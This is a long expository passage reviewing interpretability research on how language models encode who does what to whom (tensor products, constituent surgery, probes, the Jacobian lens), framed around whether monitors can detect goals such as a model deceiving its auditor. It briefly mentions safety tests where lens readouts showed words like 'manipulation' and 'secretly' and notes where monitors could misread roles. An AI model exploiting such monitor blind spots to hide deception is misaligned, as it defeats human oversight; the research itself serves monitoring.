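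The likely explanation is that networks learn to record structure when their training requires it. One can often tell whether a film review is favourable without working out who did what to whom. The same could happen with relational goals. If a network's training never depended on whether the model protected the user or the user protected the model, its vectors might contain little more than the concepts of model, user and protection. Predicting text is more demanding because the next sentence often depends on who did what, so language models might do better than the encoders of 2018.

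### What a full stop contains

A transformer language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so researchers must first choose which vectors to analyze. In the models that McCoy and colleagues studied, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the full stop is the first token whose vectors can combine information from the whole sentence. Earlier researchers had also found that punctuation marks carry information about a sentence's truth and sentiment.

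McCoy and colleagues tested seven models with public weights, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b. They chose models that could run on a single graphics processor, so the results don't cover the largest ones. For each model, they trained a second network to read the vector at the full stop and write out the sentence before it. This network reproduced every sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet" word for word. It typically did the same for more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns, and for more than half of the sentences with more varied grammar. The vector at the full stop therefore contains a good deal of information about word order.

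They then gave this second network fitted vectors instead of real ones. For simple sentences, a scheme with the roles *subject*, *verb* and *object* worked perfectly. But these sentences all had the same form, with the subject as the second word, so it was impossible to tell whether the vector recorded that the spy was the subject or only that the word *spy* came second.

The more varied sentences can separate these possibilities because they include passives, subordinate clauses and pairs of clauses joined by "and". On these sentences, two-sided word positions fitted clearly better than grammatical roles in all seven models. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their test favoured word order, since the second network had to write the words out in order. They therefore trained new versions to write out a grammatical analysis of the sentence, but word positions still fitted better. They conclude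 that the vector at the full stop mainly records the sequence of words, and that the network reading it can work out the grammar from that sequence.

Reading a relational goal from a summary vector can go wrong if the vector records word positions rather than grammatical roles. A direction that seems to represent the agent may work for active sentences but swap the agent and patient in passive ones. A reader could instead recover the words in order and parse them, or look for grammatical roles in the vectors at other tokens, where they might be easier to find.

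### Replacing everything a model knows about its input

Another weakness of the full-stop experiments is that a newly trained network might extract information from a language model's vectors that the language model itself doesn't use. To address this, McCoy and colleagues replaced the input's vectors at every layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had the model answer from the replacements.

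The experiments tested GPT-OSS on six tasks. The model had to solve arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, draw conclusions from syllogisms, and predict the output of short Python programs. It also had to turn active sentences into passives, past tense into present, and statements into questions. Its accuracy was 76 per cent on the syllogisms, 94 per cent on the passives, and above 96 per cent on the other four.

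For each task, the researchers compared schemes in which a token's vector contains only that token with schemes in which it also contains all the earlier ones. They also compared plain word positions with roles designed for the task, such as "adjective that modifies the object" or "second letter in the list called x". The most successful scheme combined earlier tokens with task-specific roles. Under this scheme, the vector at *poet* in "The spy helped the poet" is a sum of five pairs, one for each word so far. One pair binds *spy* to a role that roughly means "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". The role has to include where the word is represented because an earlier word may affect later words differently. For instance, *tall* in "The tall poet helped the spy" describes the poet and has little to do with the spy.

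With this scheme, the model's average accuracy on every task stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal, even though the fitted vectors replaced the model's own at every layer, for every input token whose vector varied between prompts. The largest drop was in arithmetic.

The scheme's better fit needs careful interpretation because it has more roles than any rival in five of the six tasks, including 1,130 for the passive task and 3,771 for the Python programs. On the syllogisms, however, it fitted better than the scheme based on word positions despite having fewer roles, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more roles. Its lead over word positions was small on the three language tasks.

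A more basic limitation is that DISCOVER goes from roles to vectors, so the researchers' own parsing program had to identify a sentence's subject and object before the replacement vectors could be built. The experiment shows that GPT-OSS can work from vectors that encode roles in this form, but not that someone who didn't know the sentence could go the other way and recover its subject from the model's own vectors.

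### Editing one part of a representation

If a vector really is a sum of role-filler pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. In the code used earlier, "the model protects the user" was (7, 4, 3, 6). To put the auditor in the model's place, subtract the contribution of *model* as agent and add that of *auditor* as agent. The net change is (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives

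(7, 4, 3, 6) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (8, 4, 4, 6),

the code for "the auditor protects the user". The same change works whoever is being protected.

Soulos and his co-authors introduced this kind of edit and called it *constituent surgery*. It is a *causal intervention*, an edit to activations made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Other interventions copy activations from one input to another or add an average taken over many examples. Constituent surgery calculates the edit from the fitted formula, so it also tests that formula. The edit usually changes every number in the vector, each by an exact amount, because the role-filler pairs share those numbers.

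On the small letter networks that pack a list into one vector, McCoy and colleagues found that such edits worked almost every time. In GPT-OSS they tried 31 types of edit across the six tasks, with 100 trials of each, and the model responded as predicted in 90.3 per cent of trials on average. A few of the results give an idea of the range:

| Edit in GPT-OSS | What changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
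| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | filler | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | filler | 95% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | roles | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | role | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | role | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | roles | 89.2% |

In one edit of the first kind, the model read −2 + 3 × −4, and the researchers changed the 3 to an 8 in its internal representation. The model then had to answer −34 instead of −14. In an edit to an adjective's role, the model read "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and then behaved as if the economists were polite. These results are much stronger evidence than the good fit alone, because they show that the model's behaviour depends on particular role-filler pairs in the way the formula predicts.

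Role edits are the most relevant to goals because swapping two numbers is the same kind of operation as swapping the protector and the protected. But an edit that seemed to change a word's grammatical role might only have changed its position, especially since word positions fitted the language tasks nearly as well.

McCoy and colleagues devised a clever test of this. They compared two edits that both move *popular* from fifth to eighth place in a sentence:

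- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

These moves are the same in word position but different in grammar, because the adjective moves to the object in one sentence and away from it in the other. For sentences like these, with a prepositional phrase, the right edit succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time and the wrong one at most 7 per cent. If the edits changed only positions, each should have worked on the other's sentence as well.

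The results were less clear for sentences with relative clauses. The right edit still succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, but in one condition the wrong edits also worked in 39 and 61 per cent of cases. GPT-OSS evidently represents grammatical structure, but in some sentences an edit designed for a different grammatical role also produces the intended output. A monitor that relied on those roles could also mistake one for another.

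### Where the fillers and the roles are

The edits described so far changed many vectors at once. To turn the spy into an astronaut in "The spy helped the poet", the researchers changed the vectors at *spy* and every later token, because their scheme assumes that each of those tokens carries a trace of *spy*. They then repeated the experiments but edited only the vector at the word being changed.

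Changing a filler this way worked almost as well as before, but changing a role succeeded substantially less often. McCoy and colleagues infer that GPT-OSS represents a word's identity mostly at the word itself and spreads information about structure over many tokens.

This suggests that, in looking for a relational goal, finding *model* and *user* may be easier than finding their roles. A monitor that inspected one token at a time could identify both and still miss who protects whom. But the result shows only that changing a role takes edits in several places, and a role might still be readable from one. Suppose the vector at *user* records that the user is being protected, and later tokens hold copies of that information. A monitor could read the role from that one vector, but editing it would leave the copies unchanged, and the model might go on behaving as before.

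### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues see their results as support for Smolensky's view that symbolic descriptions are only approximately true of neural networks. They call this view *limitivism*.

One piece of weak evidence is that the edits in GPT-OSS worked 90.3 per cent of the time rather than always. Edits might fail for other reasons. The researchers used the same role scheme at all 25 layers, although they think different layers probably encode different things. Some failures could therefore be due to a wrong hypothesis about the roles, and a better one might bring the figure closer to 100 per cent.

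Their other evidence comes from the full stops. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network that reconstructed sentences was right 71 per cent of the time when it read the model's own vectors and 96 per cent when it read the fitted ones, even though it had trained only on the model's own. McCoy and colleagues explain that the model's vectors have a role-filler structure, but with some deviations from it. In their view, the network learned to rely on the structure, and the fitted vectors have it without the deviations. The researchers leave open whether the deviations are noise or help the model combine strict rules with looser statistical knowledge.

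The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The fitted vectors are built from the sentence's actual words and their positions, so they can restore details that the model's own vector has lost. A monitor would have only the model's own vector, from which the reconstructing network got more than a quarter of these sentences wrong.

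## Shared roles or a separate direction for every pairing

The edits to GPT-OSS show that the model relies on contributions such as *spy-as-subject*, but not whether this contribution has anything in common with *spy-as-object* or *poet-as-subject*. A network could record who does what in two ways. With *composed pairs*, it encodes each role the same way for every filler, and each filler the same way in every role. With *atomic pairs*, each pairing has its own direction, so *model-as-agent* is no more related to *model-as-patient* than to *auditor-as-threat*.

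The code in which "the model protects the user" was (7, 4, 3, 6) has composed pairs, which make these contributions:

| | As agent | As patient |
|---|---|---|
| model | (1, 2, 1, 2) | (2, 4, −1, 3) |
| user | (3, 1, 3, 1) | (6, 2, 2, 4) |
| auditor | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 0, 4) |

Suppose that a reader knows every entry except the auditor as agent. In the patient column, the auditor's entry is 0.8 times the model's plus 0.4 times the user's. The same weights in the agent column give

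0.8 × (1, 2, 1, 2) + 0.4 × (3, 1, 3, 1) = (2, 2, 2, 2),

which is the missing entry. This works because the contribution W(f ⊗ r) is linear in the filler f, so weights that build the auditor's vector from two others also build its contribution in every role. In an atomic code, the missing entry could be (5, −1, 0, 2) or anything else, and the rest of the table would provide no clue.

With 1,000 fillers and 10 roles, a reader needs 10,000 labels for an atomic code, one for each pairing, but only 1,010 for a composed code, one for each filler and each role. The reader could label 9,999 pairings in the atomic code and still know nothing about the last one. In the composed code, if filler vectors have 100 dimensions, 100 independent fillers are enough to work out how any role transforms a filler. The reader could examine all 1,000 fillers in one role and 100 in each of the other nine, a total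 of 1,900 pairings, and calculate the remaining 8,100.

This matters for monitoring because examples of the most worrying combinations are often the hardest to collect. Researchers can easily find text in which a user asks a model for help, but may have few examples of a model deceiving its auditor. If the network builds its pairings from shared roles, what researchers learn from the common examples also applies to the rare ones.

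### What pairings do to a search for features

Wattenberg and Viégas consider which directions a sparse autoencoder would find if a network paired its concepts with roles. Suppose the network represents an ordered pair of concepts as x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix that rotates the second vector. With m concepts, the autoencoder will find about 2m directions, because each concept v also appears as Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo features*. With three positions, each concept would have three directions, and the autoencoder's list would not show which ones belong together.

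They suggest looking for a single linear transformation that matches up many of the duplicates. In the table above, the rule that turns (a, b, a, b) into (2a, 2b, a − b, a + b) converts every agent entry into the corresponding patient entry. Such a rule would organise the whole list. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, some matrix will turn any 1,000 independent directions into any other 1,000, even if the pairs are atomic, so the rule is only informative if it also works for fillers the researcher didn't use to find it.

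Echo features could also mislead someone who tries to change a model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one. Toxic content then has the direction v when it comes from the current token and Av when it comes from the previous one. A probe trained at the last token of a prompt, which is often a harmless function word, might find only Av. Subtracting Av everywhere would leave v in place, and the model's next word might depend mainly on v. Other researchers had already found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour is sometimes a poor one for controlling it. Wattenberg and Viégas offer echoes as a possible explanation but call their analysis speculative.

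A network that multiplies concepts together makes the search harder still, since m concepts have m² possible combinations. For 1,000 concepts that is a million combinations, and many will be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. For example, it might learn *inspiring* and *architecture* separately but see too few examples of the two together to learn the combination. The paper mentions a published list of features with one for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. This looks consistent with multiplied concepts, though an autoencoder could also have split a list of atomic concepts this way.

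### Testing pairs that the fit has never seen

In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues published a direct test of whether pairs are composed. They fitted tensor products with DISCOVER as before, but withheld some pairings from the fit. For the letter networks, no list used for fitting had A in first place, B in second, C in third, D in fourth, E in fifth or F in sixth. They then checked whether the decoder could work from fitted vectors for lists that contained these pairings. The networks themselves had trained on all the pairings, so the test concerns how they represent familiar combinations, not how they handle new ones.

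A fit might sometimes get the right answer even if the pairs are atomic, so the test needs a baseline. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose that the fit has never seen A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. To be generous, assume that it handles M, Q and W perfectly and that the decoder somehow knows which letters are left over. The decoder still has to put A, C and D into the three empty places without any information about which goes where. There are three choices for the first empty place, two for the next and one for the last, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, and only one is correct. In general, n different fillers can go into n empty places in n! ways, so no strategy can be right more often than

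1/n!.

For one to five withheld pairs, this is 100, 50, 17, 4 and 0.8 per cent. A list with a single withheld pair can't provide evidence of composition by this standard, because only one letter and one place remain.

McCoy and colleagues also checked the test on two networks whose codes they had chosen. One used a tensor product, and the other used an atomic code, which gave each pair an unrelated random vector. They trained only the decoders, because training the encoders might have made the atomic code systematic. Both networks copied lists with more than 99 per cent accuracy. DISCOVER fitted both codes well when trained on all the pairs, which confirms that a good fit alone doesn't show whether pairs are composed. On withheld pairs, it succeeded with the tensor product and failed completely with the atomic code.

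DISCOVER can fit an atomic code if it has enough dimensions to give every filler and every role its own unit, because the matrix W then becomes a table with an independent vector for each pair. McCoy and colleagues discouraged this by adding a penalty for every dimension that the filler and role vectors use. They chose the penalty's strength using one set of withheld pairs and tested it on another. For the vectors at full stops in the three language models where they compared settings, accuracy on examples with five withheld pairs was 0 per cent without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. The baseline is 0.8 per cent.

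On the final tests with more withheld pairs, the fits for the letter networks clearly beat the baseline in every case except a transformer trained to interleave letters. That failure is puzzling because the transformer's fit had made almost no mistakes on the examples used to choose the penalty, which had two withheld pairs. The full-stop vectors passed in all seven language models, although those from the first layer sometimes did no better than the baseline.

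In GPT-OSS, the fits passed on five of the six tasks and failed on arithmetic. The published figures for two withheld pairs, which come from the examples used to choose the penalty, show how large the gap was:

| GPT-OSS task | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Python programs | 93% | 100% |
| Active to passive | 100% | 100% |
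| Past to present tense | 100% | 100% |
| Statement to question | 100% | 100% |

Even with the penalty, arithmetic fell short of the 50 per cent baseline. Yet the edits that replaced a number in an arithmetic problem had nearly always worked. Those edits used pairs already included in the fit, so they would work equally well with an atomic code. Arithmetic may have fallen short because the problems used few enough numbers for the network to easily store a separate direction for each pairing. McCoy and colleagues don't settle the question, and point out that noise could also cause a failure.

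The successes on the language tasks are good evidence that GPT-OSS shares something between fillers in the same place, but they don't establish what defines that place. The researchers used rigid templates, in which the subject is always the second word, to keep withheld pairs from entering the fit in another form. A code based on word positions would therefore pass as easily as one based on grammatical roles, as with the simple sentences in the full-stop experiments.

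What the network saw in training also limits what can be read from it. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce composed vectors only for combinations the network has encountered. They compare this to a model that stores a separate vector for each word. Training might place *queen* where *king* minus *man* plus *woman* would predict, but if *queen* never appeared in training, its vector would never move there. A reader can therefore hope to understand pairings that are missing from the labelled examples, but has less reason to trust a reading of a pairing that was also missing from the network's training.

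### One fit behind four methods

Zhang and McCoy argue that tensor products explain why several methods of interpreting networks work. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and fitted a tensor product to the vectors that six models produced. Three were language models. The others were embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, typically for search. The fits accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation in the embedding models' vectors and 64 to 74 per cent in those of the language models. From these fits they constructed substitutes for four methods:

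- *Analogies.* "The doctor will see the chef", minus "the doctor will help the student", plus "the lawyer will help the student", should give "the lawyer will see the chef". The fit predicts the difference between the doctor and the lawyer as subjects. Analogies that used this prediction were at least as accurate as ones made from the models' own vectors.
- *Linear probes.* Probes calculated from the fit were usually almost as accurate as trained ones. The largest gap in the detailed results for sentences was in ModernBERT, an embedding model, where a trained probe identified the subject 99 per cent of the time and a constructed one 90 per cent.
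- *Sparse autoencoders.* The constructed ones had a feature for each pair, such as *actor* as subject. On average, they reproduced 96 per cent of the variation in the models' vectors.
- *Activation patching.* This method copies an activation from one input into the network's processing of another and measures how the output changes. Zhang and McCoy added the predicted difference between the two inputs instead, using a separate fit for each layer. Across layers and tokens, the effects had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with those of ordinary patching.

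Most of this unification doesn't depend on shared roles, because on a fixed template all four methods require only that the pairs' vectors add. If every pair has an unrelated vector and a sentence's vector is the sum of its three pairs, then *doctor-as-subject* still cancels in the analogy and *lawyer-as-subject* takes its place, as before. If the pairs' vectors are also linearly independent, a linear probe can read each of them and a sparse autoencoder can have a feature for each. Patching needs a difference between two inputs, which is then one pair's vector minus another's.

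Zhang and McCoy infer from the success of the constructed probes that subject and object probes use the same representation of each word. But their filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions for 82 words, and their role vectors had four dimensions for three roles. With that many dimensions, the fitted formula could contain an independent vector for every pair of word and role. Their argument for composition therefore has to rest on an appendix in which they withheld pairs from the fit.

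For sequences of six numbers, they withheld one number from each position and tested the fits on sequences with at least one of these withheld pairings of number and position. The decoder got every sequence right for the simple recurrent networks. For LSTMs and GRUs, recurrent networks that use gates to control what they retain, its accuracy ranged from 82 to 96 per cent. The text reports accuracy above 90 per cent for these networks, but the table gives 82 per cent for the GRU that copied sequences.

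These figures are less impressive when compared with the 1/n! baseline. If the sequences were otherwise random, about 88 per cent of them contained just one withheld pair, for which the baseline is 100 per cent. Averaged over all the sequences, the baseline would be about 94 per cent, which is also the average accuracy of the six fits. The baseline is generous because it assumes that the decoder knows which numbers are left over, and McCoy and colleagues' atomic network scored far below it. The perfect results for the simple recurrent networks are convincing, while the other results are only suggestive.

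For sentences, Zhang and McCoy withheld seven occupations as subjects and seven others as objects. The fits explained 95 per cent of the variation on sentences with these withheld pairings of occupation and role, compared with 97 per cent on other new sentences. This small drop counts against a purely atomic code, which has a separate direction for every pairing and would lose about a third of the variation if subject, verb and object contributed equally to it.

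However, the measure can't distinguish composed pairs from a bag of concepts. Each withheld subject had appeared as an object in the data used for the fit. If an embedding model's vector mostly records which words are present, the fit could therefore predict nearly all of the variation without capturing who did what. McCoy and colleagues' baseline avoids this because it treats the words as known and tests only their arrangement. The sentence test also covered the three embedding models but none of the language models.

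### An Othello board as a tensor product

Board games make good test cases because researchers know exactly what the network should represent. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) re-examines the transformer trained on records of Othello. Earlier linear probes had used three directions for each of the 64 squares, one each for empty, occupied by the current player and occupied by the opponent. These 192 directions form an atomic list, with one direction for each pairing of square and state.

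The alternative probe gives each square a role vector r and each of the three labels a filler vector f. It converts the network's 512 activations into a matrix B and scores each pairing of square and label by rᵀBf. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for labels, it matched the linear probes' 99 per cent accuracy with 57.5 per cent as many parameters. Another version replaced the square vectors with eight-dimensional vectors for rows and columns. It was almost as accurate and also had fewer parameters than the linear probes.

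Most of this saving comes from how a probe chooses among labels, not from shared structure. The probe compares the scores of three labels, so adding the same amount to all three leaves its choice unchanged. Two contrasts, such as empty against occupied and current player against opponent, can therefore replace three directions. The whole board then needs 64 × 2 = 128 dimensions. The version with rows and columns also has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128, so it compresses nothing, and Lee and colleagues say that a probe of this size can simply re-express the linear probes.

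The version with 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions compresses the board by only 16 per cent. The four centre squares are never empty and need one contrast each, so the full board requires 60 × 2 + 4 = 124 dimensions. Counting two contrasts for all 64 squares would give 128 dimensions and a compression of 19 per cent.

Lee and colleagues also compressed the linear probes with a standard method that keeps only a matrix's most important directions. When the compressed probes had as many parameters as the tensor product probe, their accuracy fell to 85 per cent. This comparison favours the tensor product probe, which had 104 dimensions while the compressed probes had only 80. The compressed probes needed 120 dimensions to reach 99 per cent. The compression method also preserves the original weights as closely as possible, whereas the tensor product probe was trained for accuracy. Training a new linear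 probe limited to 104 dimensions would be a fairer test.

As a control, Lee and colleagues gave each square-colour pair a random vector and represented a board as the sum of its 64 pairs. This code is atomic, yet a tensor product probe still read it with 99 per cent accuracy, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the Othello network's pairs are composed. The interventions don't show this either. When the researchers changed squares in the network's representation and checked which moves it then predicted as legal, edits based on linear probes and on tensor products both left almost no errors.

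The square vectors differ from those of the control. For the Othello network, about 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours in the vector space were also its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 per cent for the random code. So the network's directions are partly related, but the similarity is between roles and doesn't establish that a change of colour has the same effect on every square. Withholding some square-colour pairs from the probe's training would test that directly, but Lee and colleagues report no such test. They also don't claim that the network itself uses a tensor product.

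### Codes that a linear probe cannot read

A network can also compose its pairs in a way that linear probes fail to decode. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) reported this problem in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*. Their result is one of several that count against the view that every concept has its own direction. Zhang and McCoy reply that tensor products can accommodate it. In their own GRUs and LSTMs, both the linear probes they trained and the ones they constructed had trouble with some positions. But when they replaced the networks' vectors with fitted ones, the decoders almost always gave the right answer.

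An invented example shows how both results can be true. A network could store two digits in a single number by weighting the first by 1 and the second by 0.1. The sequence 2, 7 becomes 2.7, and 7, 2 becomes 7.2. This is a tensor product with the one-dimensional role vectors (1) and (0.1), and it encodes each digit the same way in both positions. But no linear probe can recover the first digit exactly, because it would need a single multiplier that turns the first role into 1 and the second into 0. A later layer could still recover both digits using a nonlinear step, such as dropping everything after the decimal point.

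So Zhang and McCoy's reply is a sound defence of tensor products, although they tested it on their own networks rather than on those of Csordás and colleagues. It is less useful to a monitor, which has to recover the sequence from the vector. When the roles overlap as much as they do in 2.7, recovering the sequence takes a nonlinear reader, even if the monitor knows the exact formula.

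## Can a readout show who does what to whom?

Every method described so far needs a hypothesis about fillers and roles before it can interpret a vector. Someone monitoring a language model would prefer a tool that translated the model's representations directly into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool, built at Anthropic. Its output is a list of words, which can't state who does what to whom. Other readouts produce logical propositions or English sentences, which can state this but can also be wrong.

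### How the lens turns a vector into a list

The tool is called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the residual stream at one layer and token, and work out how a tiny change to it would alter the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones. The matrix of these effects is a Jacobian.
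2. Average the Jacobians over many tokens in 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix J for each layer and evens out effects that depend on a particular context.
3. Multiply an activation by J to estimate its effect on the final layer.
4. Rescale the result and multiply it by W, the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token. Then sort the tokens by score.

Each row of WJ is the direction for one token. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed *spider* in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's *spider* component for *ant*, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time.

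Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. The *workspace*, or J-space, is the set of all vectors formed by adding a few of them with positive weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which information becomes conscious when many brain processes gain access to it.

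The output is a list because every token has one direction and one score. There is a direction for *model* and another for *deceive*, but none for *model as the one who deceives*. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout with *spider*, *legs* and *eight* shows that these concepts are present but not how they fit together. They think the model may well impose further structure on the concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends readouts of this type to concepts that take several tokens to write, but still scores each concept separately.

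The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the complete set of scores could determine the whole vector, including the roles. Most of the information loss comes from keeping only the highest scores. The sizes of those scores might still depend on who the agent is, so only an experiment can show whether the workspace records roles.

The answer matters for monitoring. In Anthropic's safety tests, the lens showed words such as *leverage* and *manipulation*, and in a model trained to write malicious code, it showed *secretly* and *trick*. Those words would be a good reason to look at a transcript more closely. But *manipulation* could appear because the model plans to manipulate someone or because it suspects someone is manipulating it.

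### Testing the workspace for roles

Dawlah and colleagues ran the experiment on three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. The test sentences are about doctors and nurses, teachers and students, and drivers and passengers rather than models and users. They come in families of four that vary a person's role and position separately. After each sentence, the model reads "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The", and the researchers record how likely each participant is as the next word. One family, with a lawyer as the second participant, gave these results:

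| Sentence | "doctor" | "lawyer" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 99.4% | 0.02% | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 99.5% | 0.02% | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 26.7% | 72.6% | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 8.5% | 90.9% | −2.38 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so they are positive when the model favours the doctor. The model favours the right person every time, but by a smaller margin when the lawyer does the treating, perhaps because it associates treating with doctors.

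There were 50 families for each combination of three pairs of people and four grammatical constructions, for a total of 600 families and 2,400 sentences per model. The researchers took activations about three-quarters of the way through each model and trained linear probes to tell whether a given person was the agent or the patient. One probe read the full residual stream, another read only the workspace part, built from the 16 most active lens directions, and a third read everything except that part. Because 16 directions hold less information than thousands, a fourth probe read a random 16-dimensional subspace as a control.

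The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Source | Familiar pair, end of sentence | New pair, at the person's name | New pair, end of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 97.5–98.9% | 59.4–64.4% | 28.3% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 94.9–98.4% | 60.3–62.6% | 28.1% |
| Random subspace | 58.9–64.3% | 57.5–71.3% | below 50% |
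| Workspace | 57.3–58.7% | 51.0–52.4% | 32.0% |

The main result, in the first column, is that the state at the end of a sentence contains almost complete information about who did what, and nearly all of it survives when the workspace is removed. The workspace itself does no better than a random subspace of equal size. Dawlah and colleagues say it does worse, but in the two Gemma models the difference is only 1.6 percentage points. The comparison also slightly favors the random subspace, which is easier for a probe to learn because it stays the same, while the 16 lens directions change from sentence to sentence.

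A linear probe might also be the wrong tool. In a tensor product, a linear reader can recover the role of a filler it knows, but a reader that multiplies activations together can do so for an unfamiliar one. Write a single pair f ⊗ r as a grid T. Then

TᵀT = (f · f) r rᵀ,

which depends on the filler only through its length. The researchers tried a probe that uses such products. It scored 52 per cent on the workspace in Qwen and 45 per cent in Gemma-3-12B, again below the random subspace, so this explanation is unlikely.

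### How far the probes generalise

The near-perfect scores come from probes that were trained on the same two people in other sentences. Such a probe could learn one pattern for a doctor treating a nurse and an unrelated one for a nurse treating a doctor. Dawlah and colleagues therefore trained probes on two of the pairs and tested them on the third, to find out whether the probes had learned something about agents in general.

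At the end of the sentence, the probe on the full stream was right only 28 per cent of the time. Reversing its answers would have made it right 72 per cent of the time, so it had learned a systematic pattern that was reversed for the new pair. The researchers attribute this to the probing set-up, and they are probably right, since the workspace scored 32.0 per cent in all three models and such different networks would be unlikely to agree so closely unless the set-up was responsible. But the near-perfect figures come from the same position, and there is no evidence that they would carry over to an auditor and a model.

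At the person's name, probes on the full stream did better than chance with new pairs. But accuracies of about 60 per cent are too low to support Dawlah and colleagues' conclusion that the stream has a role direction there that works for any filler. In Qwen, the random subspace beat the full stream, by 71 per cent to 59. The subspace can't contain more information than the stream it comes from, so the probe on the full stream must have learned details of its two training pairs that didn't apply to the third. Training on dozens of pairs might reveal a much clearer role direction. McCoy and colleagues' tests with withheld pairings are better evidence that language models share structure between fillers, though they didn't separate role from word position.

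The workspace result is also limited because the question about who treated someone came after the sentence, so it couldn't affect the activations there. Gurnee and colleagues found that a question asked beforehand can change what enters the workspace. When Claude continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to report the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the same passage. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, models can also use correct grammar without the workspace. Identifying the agent of a simple sentence may be equally automatic, in which case the role might enter the workspace only when the model needs it for something else.

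A monitor usually reads a model that nobody has asked about roles, so the experiment is realistic in that respect. But a model planning to deceive its user would need to know who was deceiving whom. Reading a sentence about a doctor doesn't require that kind of reasoning, so the workspace might contain more about roles when a model is planning a deception.

### Information a model has and information it uses

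A word in the lens, like information that a probe decodes, may not affect what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and the word *Spanish* appeared whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text. They then replaced it with *French* in the workspace. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

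Dawlah and colleagues therefore tried to change roles by editing activations. For each person, they calculated the direction that most increased the model's preference for answering the question with that person's name rather than the other's. Pushing Gemma-3-12B's activations along this direction raised the log-odds by 0.94, and pushing them the opposite way lowered the log-odds by 0.99. A push of the same size in a random direction had almost no effect.

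That could simply make the model more likely to output "doctor". In the family shown above, the log-odds average 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A push that interferes with the roles should narrow this gap, whereas one that adds 1 to every figure would leave it unchanged. In all three models, the push affected the gap no more than a push towards someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef.

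The choice of direction almost guaranteed this result. The direction contrasts two answers rather than two roles, so it is close to the difference between the lens directions for *doctor* and *nurse*. The researchers also tried a direction that contrasted the roles, by subtracting the average activation for patients from the average for agents, but it was too unstable to use at the end of the sentence.

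The edits may also have been too weak. As a check, the researchers exchanged the lens components of two people, which should have made the model name the other person. The check required the probability of the other person's name to rise by at least five percentage points, but it rose by less than half a point in every model. Gurnee and colleagues had made their successful exchanges at every token and across a range of layers, whereas these edits changed one token at one layer. Dawlah and colleagues accept that the failed check leaves open whether the direction has nothing to do with roles or the edit was too weak to affect them.

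In the last experiment, they removed the ten most active lens directions and compared how much this damaged the model's ability to answer the question about roles and to recall which of the two people matched a professional description. When they did this at the person's name in Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on roles fell from 99 to 74 per cent. Relative to its starting level, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27.5 percentage points more on roles than on recall. When they removed random directions, this gap was 0.6 points. Two other versions of the lens gave similar results. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence made no difference.

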